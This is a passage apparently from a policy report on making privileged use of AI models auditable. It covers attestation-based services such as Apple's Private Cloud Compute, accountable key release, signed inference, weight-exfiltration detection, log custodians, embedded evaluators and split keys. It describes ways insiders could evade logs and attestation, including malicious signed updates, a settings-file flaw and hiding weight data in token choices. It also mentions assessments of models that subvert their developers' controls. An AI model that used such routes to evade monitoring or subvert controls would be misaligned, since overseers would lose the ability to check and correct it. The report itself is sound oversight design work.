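None of this works well for an account that is exempt from logging on a shared engine, where many people's requests run together on the same chips. An executive's few questions would be too small to stand out from each server's normal variation. The company would need an engine or hardware that will not run unrecorded work to prevent such use. Reviewers would need a record of the exemption to learn that such use was possible, and that record is far easier to find than a few thousand tokens among billions. The company could log every new exemption and send a copy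 of the entry to someone outside the executive's control. The instruction alleged at the labour board was to keep no record of the accounts' creation, which is when an outsider could most easily have noticed them.

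## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and signed inference: making the record a condition of running the model

An AI company could rule out exempt accounts if its machines could not run a model without leaving a record. Apple built something close to this in Private Cloud Compute, a service introduced in 2024 that handles iPhone requests needing a larger AI model than the phone can run. The phone sends these requests only to servers whose software Apple has entered in a public log. Apple deliberately keeps no record of who asks what. An access log would have to record who uses the model, but a company could build one from many of the same parts.

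### How the phone checks a server

A large model can't work on encrypted text, so the administrator of an ordinary cloud server could read customers' requests. Customers have only the provider's promise that nobody does. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a series of checks meant to replace that promise.

1. **Secure boot.** As a server starts, it checks that Apple has signed each piece of software before running it. Nobody can load other software later.
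2. **Attestation.** The server computes a hash of the code it can run, which engineers call a *measurement*. A security processor signs a statement that contains the measurement and the server's public key.
3. **Publication.** Apple puts the measurement of every release in an append-only public log. It also publishes the software, so researchers can inspect it and compare the hashes.
4. **Encryption.** The phone looks for the server's measurement in the log. If it is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

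Apple could start a server with unlogged software, but phones would not send it any requests, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

An Apple engineer who wanted to copy one politician's requests would have to write a version of the software that saved them, get Apple to sign it, and enter its measurement in the log, where researchers could find it. She would also struggle to pick out the politician, because another company's relay hides each phone's internet address and the phone's credential does not identify its owner. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging its measurement, so a malicious version could run for weeks before an outsider could read it.

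Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to type commands into a running machine. They also have no general-purpose logging and delete each request after answering it, so an investigator would find no record on them of what someone had asked.

Outsiders can do some of the checking themselves. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each release, running it on a Mac and verifying that the log is consistent.

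In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) confirm in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service and still approves all the software. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement when a cloud partner holds its model's weights, because the developer would control which software could run the model even though it didn't own the machines.

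### Similar services at Meta and Google

Meta's version handles WhatsApp features such as message summaries. It runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes that such systems encrypt the memory with keys that the protected area controls. The phone compares the server's measurement with a log kept by an outside company, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* identifies that company as Cloudflare.

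Cloudflare also logs hashes of the prompts that the service gives its model, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). These prompts are presumably the standing instructions, not users' messages. If xAI had used such a log for Grok, and its software had rejected unlogged prompts, the person who changed Grok's instructions at night would have left an entry in another company's log.

At launch, Google's service relied more on Google's own checks. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) reports that the company publishes hashes of its server software before using it to handle requests. But Google's internal systems decided which machines had passed attestation, and outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though this was planned. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that reviewers from NCC Group found three problems in the attestation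 system.

### Releasing a key only for logged requests

A phone owner wants her device to reject unlogged servers because this protects her messages. An executive running an unreleased model would be happy to use an unlogged server, so enforcement has to depend on something he needs, most obviously the key that decrypts the model's weights.

*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) describes a way to make logging a condition of decrypting messages. Anyone who has both an encrypted message and its key can decrypt it without leaving a trace, so Ryan locks the key inside a hardware device. The device stores the last top hash it received from a Merkle tree log, and decrypts a message only after receiving an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the stored hash.

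An AI company could encrypt its weights and put the key in such a device. The test engineer's next session would then go as follows:

1. **Request.** She submits the model version, computing power and purpose, and the head of testing signs the request.
2. **Log entry.** The log operator adds the request to the tree, and outside witnesses sign the new top hash.
3. **Proofs.** The operator returns an inclusion proof for the entry and a consistency proof from the top hash stored in the device.
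4. **Attestation.** The server that will run the model creates a new public key. Its chip signs a statement containing that key, the server's measurement and a random number that the device has just issued.
5. **Key release.** The device checks the proofs, the signatures and the measurement. If everything is in order, it encrypts the weights key so that only this server can read it.
6. **Inference.** The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the session. At the end it sends the transcript's hash to the log and erases the key.

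In the toy tree from the section on cryptography, a device that had stored the top hash 401 would accept 656 if it came with a valid consistency proof. It would reject 268, the top hash of the tree with the edited entry.

The operator could still give the device a private version of the log that auditors never see. To detect this, Ryan proposes having the device sign its latest top hash together with something nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. An auditor then knows the signature is recent and can check the hash against her own copy of the log. If the company refuses her access to the device, she should assume the agreement has broken down. She would also need a list of all the devices that hold the key, like Apple's hardware ledger, because an unlisted device could follow a private log indefinitely.

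Some of the parts needed to make logging a condition of running a model already exist. Intel's *What's New* describes an attestation service that is separate from the cloud provider. A company can use the service's signed results to decide whether to release a key. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, including Ryan, 2023) describes a working system. With 300,000 log entries, each decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and the system could identify a malicious decryptor within 69 milliseconds. These times are short compared with a typical model call, though a company would also have to wait for its witnesses to sign.

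### Loading the model once and logging every question

At 10 gigabytes a second, a server needs 100 seconds to load the weights of a one-terabyte model, so a company would load them once and use them for thousands of sessions. The device would then require a log entry for loading the weights but not for the questions that followed.

The server's software would have to make the second check, by not answering a request until it received proof that the request was in the log. Attestation makes this enforceable, because the device would release the weights only to servers whose measured software included the check. To save time, the company could log requests in batches. If it closed a batch every tenth of a second, each request would wait at most that long for its batch to close.

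The permission to use the weights could also expire. If each server had to renew it every hour with a fresh proof from the log, the model would stop within an hour of an executive switching off the log. OpenAI's Control Room has a similar property, but OpenAI controls its rules. In this design, an outside party could hold the list of measurements that the key device accepts.

An accidental failure of the log would also stop the model. Running two logs and several devices that hold the keys would make this less likely, but staff would still want an unencrypted copy of the weights for emergencies. Anyone who could reach that copy could run the model without being logged.

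The device also does not check whether a use is proper. Ryan designed his protocol to guarantee only that people can detect a decryption, and he leaves it to a separate system to set the rules about who may request one and when. An executive who logs "strategy work" will get the key even if he then uses the model to plan a campaign against a journalist.

### Who could still run the model without a record

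The protocol fails against someone who already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. Training produces unencrypted weights, and researchers need them unencrypted again to fine-tune the model. A company that encrypted only the finished model would leave every checkpoint and altered copy unencrypted.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes ways the company has considered to close this gap. In February 2026, its list of possible security projects included a study of confidential computing (the use of trusted execution environments) throughout model research and development, and a pilot in which staff would use models only through a software interface, even for research and training, and never handle the raw weights. The pilot would prevent a researcher from loading the weights and running her own script. In April, Anthropic began work on two other projects instead.

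Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) point out that when a key is split among several people, the holders can work together to decrypt data without anyone detecting it. They propose encryption that forces the holders to produce incriminating proof whenever they decrypt. Without something like that, splitting the key would be little safer than trusting one device if all the holders reported to the same chief executive.

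Whoever approves software updates could approve a version that skips the log for one user. The server would report that version's measurement accurately, and the device would release the key because the version was approved. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that attestation alone can't guarantee that software has no flaws or backdoors. Someone independent has to read each version before it runs. An AI company could require an outside reviewer's signature on every update, but this would probably slow urgent repairs.

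The chip maker could also defeat the check by certifying a fake machine or building a weakness into a real one. Ryan suggests that several companies with reputations to protect could make the device jointly. In the Google data centres it uses, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. On its original servers, Apple designs the chip, signs the software and runs the service, so users have to trust Apple for all three.

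### When attestation passes anyway

An insider might not need help from any of these people if the system has ordinary bugs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an audit of Meta's service before launch. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left the remaining eight unfixed, which the auditors considered low-risk or informational.

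In one case, the server read a settings file after computing its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used that file to load extra code, such as code that copied every message, and attestation would still have passed. At an AI company, the same flaw could let an insider load code that skipped the access log.

Attestations also contained no evidence of when the server had made them. An attacker who broke into a server once could have kept its attestation and keys and used them to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. The random number in step 4 of the procedure above prevents this.

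Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two more high-severity problems that an AI company could easily repeat. The servers did not verify the attestation of the graphics chips running the model, and outsiders could not rebuild the software images to confirm that they matched the source code. The report also lists the public log's dependence on the honesty of one central party, which several witnesses would reduce.

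These bugs are fixable, and Trail of Bits concludes that trusted hardware can work if developers are rigorous. Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Researchers have published them against the protected environments of both AMD and Intel, the two largest makers of server processors. Meta accepts that such attacks could defeat its guarantees or make a compromised machine look genuine.

This matters more for an access log than for WhatsApp, because a thief has to get into the data centre, while an AI company's leaders may control the building and employ its guards. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, fits a tamper switch, and has an unaffiliated observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. An AI company could copy all of this. It could also put the devices that hold the key in a building run by someone else, which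 would protect the key but not the weights once a server had decrypted them.

### Anthropic's signed tokens

Anthropic's approach is instead to check the model's outputs. It aimed to build a prototype by September 2026 that could tie each output to a specific set of weights. It was concerned that a sophisticated attacker might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker's aims.

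On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and was running it on production inference. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have already exposed one extremely rare fault, which turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it wants high confidence that the token stream is intact and thinks there are several ways to achieve that.

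The harmless fault suggests that the signatures can pick up very small errors in real traffic. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch attackers, who would try to change the text before the system signed it or steal the signing key. Anthropic gave no error rates for the prototype. It reported that its separate work on highly secure research environments had not focused on physical controls, but it added data-centre security to its goals in the same update.

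A signature on a model's tokens shows that nobody has changed the text since a particular machine signed it. If someone loaded a copy of the model fine-tuned not to refuse requests onto that machine, the signatures on its answers would still be valid. Inference verification is meant to detect this swap, so it could also confirm that the weights used match the hash in a log entry.

### Checking an answer by running the model again

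To produce text, a model gives each possible next token a score, and a program called a sampler uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. A verifier with the same weights, prompt and random numbers can repeat the calculation and should usually get the same tokens. The match is rarely perfect, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently.

Researchers therefore look for more mismatches than rounding would explain. Suppose, with invented figures, that rounding changes 2% of tokens and a slightly altered model changes 2.5%. In a 200-token answer, the verifier would expect four mismatches from the unaltered model and five from the altered one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. In 10,000 tokens, she would expect 200 and 250, a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations.

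*DiFR* (2025) reports that a token-based check of this kind reliably detects a wrongly configured model in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The check requires no change to standard inference software and no extra communication. But it verifies the batch as a whole, so a short answer from a different model could go unnoticed among many from the correct one. An executive's request for advice, for example, may need only a few hundred tokens. A second version compares the model's internal calculations and can detect small deviations using a single token, so it would suit the most sensitive sessions better.

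Verification can also help stop theft of the weights. A compromised server can hide weight data in ordinary-looking answers by choosing among plausible next tokens. The access log would record those sessions correctly but would not reveal the theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks the token choices. In tests on one open model, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. At the level of traffic it assumes, the paper estimates that stealing the weights of a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

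Even a false-positive rate of 0.01%, if it applies to each token, would generate 100,000 false flags an hour on the cluster in the previous section, which produces 1 billion tokens an hour. The check also flags harmless bugs, like the one Anthropic found. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the false alarms by counting mismatches over whole responses and accumulating the evidence. Its test can run indefinitely while keeping the chance of even one false alarm below a chosen limit, as long as its initial calibration still holds. A company that updates its chips and software every few weeks would need to keep checking the calibration.

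### What a signature adds to the log entry

The table shows how these methods apply to the fields in the test engineer's sample entry if the company both signs the output and verifies which weights produced it.

| Field | What the signed and verified output confirms |
|---|---|
| Person | Nothing, unless the signature also covers her login |
| Authoriser | Nothing |
| Model version | Which weights produced the answer, within the test's error rate |
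| Safeguards | Refusals, if removing them changed the weights; not whether an output filter was on |
| Computing power | Roughly, from the number of signed tokens |
| Declared purpose | Nothing |
| Time | Only if the signature includes a time from a trusted clock |
| Transcript hash | That the output is genuine, and the prompt too if the signature covers it |

So signatures make the log's technical fields more reliable but do almost nothing for the fields about people. They also do not show by themselves that the log is complete, because someone can leave a validly signed answer out of it.

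Numbering the signatures would help reveal unlogged answers, even though the log's own sequence numbers don't. If protected hardware numbered each answer as the server produced it, a jump from answer 5,016 to answer 5,018 in the log would show that one was missing. An executive whose account was exempt from logging would leave a gap for every answer he received from that server. He could avoid this only by using a copy of the model on a server without the counter.

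## Who should hold the records

A gap in the numbering of a server's answers will expose an executive's unlogged session only if someone has the log, notices the gap and is willing to ask him about it. The *log custodian* is the party that stores the log and controls who may read it. When choosing a custodian, it helps to ask whether the people recorded can put pressure on it, whether it can understand the entries, whether it could abuse them, and whether it will act on what it finds.

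### The candidates

| Custodian | Pressure from the people recorded | Understanding of the entries | Scope for abuse | Will it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | High, because executives can dismiss its members | Best of all | Spying on colleagues, hiding its own use | Yes against junior staff, rarely against leaders |
| Board committee or trust | Moderate, higher if the chief executive helped choose it | Poor without expert help | Ammunition for boardroom disputes | It can dismiss a chief executive, but may hesitate |
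| Cloud provider | Moderate, because the developer is a large customer | Sees machines and traffic, not purposes | High if it also builds rival models | Only if a contract or law requires it |
| Outside auditor | High if the developer pays and can replace it | Good, given enough access | Leaks, or favours to other clients | It can report but not punish |
| Regulator | Low from staff, higher from lobbyists and politicians | Often short of experts | Surveillance of companies and critics | Strong powers, used unevenly |
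| Legislature or court | Low | Poor without technical staff | Partisan leaks | Slowly, and a court needs a case |
| Several at once | Low, if they are truly independent | They can pool their knowledge | Low, if none can read alone | Any one can raise the alarm, but each may wait for the others |

The developer's security team would know whether the test engineer's run 12 exists and could stop a session within minutes, so it needs a copy of the log no matter who else has one. But its members work for the chief executive, and many of them have privileged access themselves.

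A board can dismiss the chief executive, which the security team cannot do, but directors who use that power can lose their own seats. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days he had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Evidence from a log might have helped those directors explain their decision, but staff and investors could still have put the same pressure on them.

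Directors also need someone to read the log for them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team inside the company that reports directly to the board. The team could check who can reach unreleased models and whether the logs record what they should. Such checks rely mostly on ordinary IT audit skills and go out of date more slowly than tests of a model's behaviour. The paper suggests employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. It acknowledges that in-house auditors are less independent, and cites an earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

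Letting cloud providers read the records could create a conflict of interest, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft build their own models as well as renting computers to other developers. But a provider can store an encrypted copy that it can't read, which would make the records much harder to delete.

A court can compel a company to produce records once somebody sues. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit like this could reveal an access log, but a plaintiff needs some evidence before suing.

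### One store for a whole industry

US securities regulators have tried putting every firm's records in a single store. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation, partly because records of orders were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows each order in US-listed shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation. A regulator can use it to find one trader's orders across several brokers, which no single broker's records would show.

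Brokers began reporting to the central store only in 2020, after the first contractor had lost the job. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the store to cost at most about $55 million a year to run. By 2024 the annual budget was roughly $250 million.

The original plan would also have collected customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Critics said this would let the government watch every investor without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing, and would attract thieves. Hackers had already broken into the SEC's filing system in 2016. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers and full birth dates in 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual investors. Each investor still has a code, so a regulator who sees a suspicious pattern can ask the broker for the name.

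Investors also sued in Texas in 2024, arguing that the system amounts to an unconstitutional search. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan in a case brought by a trade association and the large trading firm Citadel Securities. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers, and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. That autumn the SEC relaxed some technical requirements to save money.

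A central store of AI access logs would be far smaller, and so presumably much cheaper. It would also be less useful, because few people apart from outside testers and officials have privileged access at more than one developer. Separate stores in a common format would probably be enough.

The use of codes is worth copying, but an outside auditor should hold the list that matches codes to names. A broker has little reason to hide a customer's name from the SEC, whereas an AI company might not want to admit that one of the codes belongs to its chief executive.

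### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies as *embedded evaluators*. These evaluators might seem like natural people to keep or read an access log.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking to staff. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The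 joint business is a bigger worry than the fee because Accenture could lose much more than one contract if it embarrassed Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called this a separate project in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

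Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up.

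METR still published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's independence probably helped it publish these conclusions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers give it model access and usage credits.

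Altman had promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, in training, tests and internal use | Agreed models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
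| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a wider study of monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The blog thezvi explains that Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo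 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the people Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee.

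Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, so Apollo has accepted less than it thought necessary.

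OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The new terms improve on those of June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the time.

### Would these evaluators see an access log?

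None of the announced assessments examines which employees used which models, or why. Apollo's study of internal use and METR's monitoring records come closest, but both concern misbehaviour by models. thezvi makes a related complaint that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The terms would also work badly for an investigation of executives. If an engineer told Apollo that her boss had ordered an unlogged session, Apollo could not publish this on her word alone. If the boss's office chose the approved list, she might never get to speak to Apollo at all. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would cover the models that matter most to an access log.

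The unredacted report to the board committee is the best part of these agreements for this purpose. The public doesn't need to read a chief executive's log entries as long as someone with the power to dismiss that executive reads them. The auditor should also be able to publish a short finding, such as "the log was incomplete in March", without publishing the evidence for it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between an auditor and a developer, and rely less on payment by the companies they audit. It also calls for a public body to oversee them. The paper grades audits on four levels. Today's best practice reaches the first, and only the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers the third and fourth technically unfeasible for now. Its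 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain from more auditing but would also have to follow the stricter rules.

Companies resist giving auditors access largely because they fear losing trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much access different audits need in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of questions it could ask and the number of a model's internal layers it could see. More questions and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internal layers when the task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. Seeing those layers was decisive for detecting a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

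These were simulations and did not involve access logs, but they suggest that companies should give auditors the access their question requires. Someone auditing an access log needs the entries, the staff list, the test plans and the chip meters, but rarely the training code or the weights. This material can still reveal a company's plans, but it gives a rival much less than the evidence METR reviewed at Anthropic.

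### Government users

Under zero data retention, the developer may have no records to hold when an official uses its model. If the work is classified, most outside auditors can't read the log entries. Government access is also growing. Forethought says a recent executive order gives some parts of the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Forethought proposed in 2026 requiring comprehensive logging of government AI use and making the logs federal records. An agency may not destroy federal records, even classified ones, without authority from the National Archives. Federal record status would have made it harder to justify deleting logs like those the whistleblower described at the labour board. It wouldn't cover everyone, because the records of the president and his closest staff come under a separate law that leaves him in charge of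 them during his term.

Forethought also wants software to automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, ideally ones like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court or congressional committees. The court has staff with security clearances and can refuse to renew a programme. But it has no investigators of its own, and it learned of the FBI's unrecorded filter only from government lawyers. A committee can summon witnesses and withhold money, though it may be reluctant to do so if the president's party controls it.

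Like OpenAI's monitors, a system that flags only the AI's behaviour could miss a commander who asks an obedient model to list the officers most likely to resist an unlawful order.

Forethought acknowledges that legislatures often lack the access and skills for this work. It wants more capacity at the GAO and better protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress. It thinks these rules are achievable because Congress could add them to the military and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. It also accepts that some rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers those that reduce capability only slightly.

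An agency's inspector general could read classified entries, but the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Donald Trump removed about 17 of them in one night. It would be safer for the agency to keep the entries on its own secure network and send the log's top hash to the inspector general, a court and a committee. A sudden rise in the number of entries might hint at an operation, so the agency could add dummy entries to keep the number steady.

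### What the law requires

| Law | Logs | Internal use | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must record events automatically; companies keep the logs for at least six months | No general duty to log staff use of unreleased models | The Code of Practice requires assurance for the board, which insiders may provide |
| California SB 53 | No duty to log staff use | Developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries | None |
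| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duty to log staff use | A similar description of risk management | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only what a developer's own safety plan promises | Covered if the plan covers it | Required from January 2028 |

The EU's logging duty for high-risk systems does not apply yet. It is strictest for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended and who verified the result, which shows that European lawmakers can write rules about individual users. But the Act excludes military and national security systems, and most research and testing before a product goes on sale, so it leaves out many of the official's and the test engineer's sessions.

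The Act's Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed, requires companies to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting to the board. Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors could do this and could also check the logging.

California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face breach did not trigger it, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside a test. If an executive used an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a journalist, that would almost certainly not trigger it either.

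The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress. Goyal and colleagues mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of leading AI companies, but an auditor can't reconstruct a log the company never kept. A short federal rule requiring developers to log privileged access and give the top hash to an outsider would fill a gap in all four laws in the table.

### Splitting the key

Several custodians can share control of an encrypted log so that none of them can read it alone. The company encrypts each entry with a public key, and a program splits the matching private key into five shares. Any three shares are enough to recover the private key, while two reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this splitting method in 1979.

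Suppose the private key is 300. The program picks two random numbers, here 120 and 7, and computes a share for each holder x from 1 to 5:

f(x) = 300 + 120x + 7x², keeping the remainder after division by 997

| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | 1 | 427 |
| Board committee | 2 | 568 |
| Outside auditor | 3 | 723 |
| Regulator | 4 | 892 |
| Court-appointed monitor | 5 | 78 |

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, and the key is its value at x = 0. For the first three holders, the calculation is

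3 × 427 − 3 × 568 + 723 = 300

If only the security team and the board committee pool their shares, they get −423 plus the auditor's share, which they don't know. That share could be any number from 0 to 996, and each would give a different key, so they can't rule out any key. If three holders lose their shares, the remaining two can't recover the key either, and nobody can read the log again.

The best number of shares to require depends on whether it is worse to grant an improper request or to block a proper one. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request and a 20% chance of being unable or unwilling to help with a proper one. If the holders behave independently, the chances are as follows.

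| Shares needed | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three of the five shares to read the log looks like a sensible compromise, but the holders may not be independent. A chief executive could put pressure on both the security team and the board committee, and would then need only one more share. The company should therefore control at most two shares, so that it can neither read the log by itself nor block the other three holders from reading it.

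Anyone who rebuilds the whole key can read every entry from then on. The holders can avoid this by each applying their own share to one entry and combining only the results, so the full key never exists in one place. Three of them could still collude in secret, so a device like the one Ryan proposed should hold each share and log every use.

A split key also doesn't prevent deletion, so at least two organisations need a copy of the encrypted log. Decrypting with a split key is too slow for the security team, which has to react to a thief within minutes. The team could read ordinary entries directly, while the split key protects transcripts and the entries of people senior enough to punish whoever reads them.

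### Publishing everything later

Under a more radical proposal, a developer would record everything that happens inside the company and bind itself to publish the full record ten years later, by a method that nobody could easily stop. The person who suggested this called it untested.

The delay would weaken the trade-secret objection, since a ten-year-old model would probably have little commercial value. It would also reduce the need for a brave custodian, because publication would not depend on anyone deciding to accuse the chief executive. Several archives in different countries could each hold an encrypted copy and a share of the key. They would have to agree to release nothing early and to ignore later instructions from the company.

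One objection is that US courts could order the company to hand over the recordings long before the ten years were up. Staff who expected this might move their frank discussions to personal phones, as the bankers did. Some material would still be dangerous after ten years, such as a helpful-only model's instructions for making a weapon, and employees' private conversations would deserve protection for longer. Publishing only the access log, with the names of senior users, would avoid most of these problems and still show who used which model and for what declared purpose.

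Publishing the records years later can't stop a theft or a coup in progress. An executive who expects to control the state in ten years will not fear what an archive might publish then. But he would need help from engineers who can't be sure he will succeed, and they would know that their names were in the records too.

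## Checking the records without exposing users or trade secrets

A conversation with a model may contain a patient's diagnosis, an unannounced research plan or the name of someone an intelligence agency is watching. If a company stores such conversations with its access log, thieves, litigants and managers will all have reasons to want them. But with only the log, a reviewer may learn only that an executive used an unreleased model for "strategy work" one evening, and not whether he drafted a budget or planned a campaign against a journalist.

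### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have destroyed, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered new chats until late September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because the company had no copies of their conversations.

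Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news organisations then asked OpenAI for 120 million conversations and accepted its offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, because the other conversations could also show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. On 5 January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order for all 20 million.

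Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy. He thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected their privacy well enough. He also noted that OpenAI owned the logs and that courts don't have to choose the least intrusive method, according to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* (2026).

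Removing names only partly protects users, since someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and an employer may still be recognisable. The users had no part in the dispute. Any AI company that stores transcripts should assume that an opponent in an unrelated lawsuit may one day read them.

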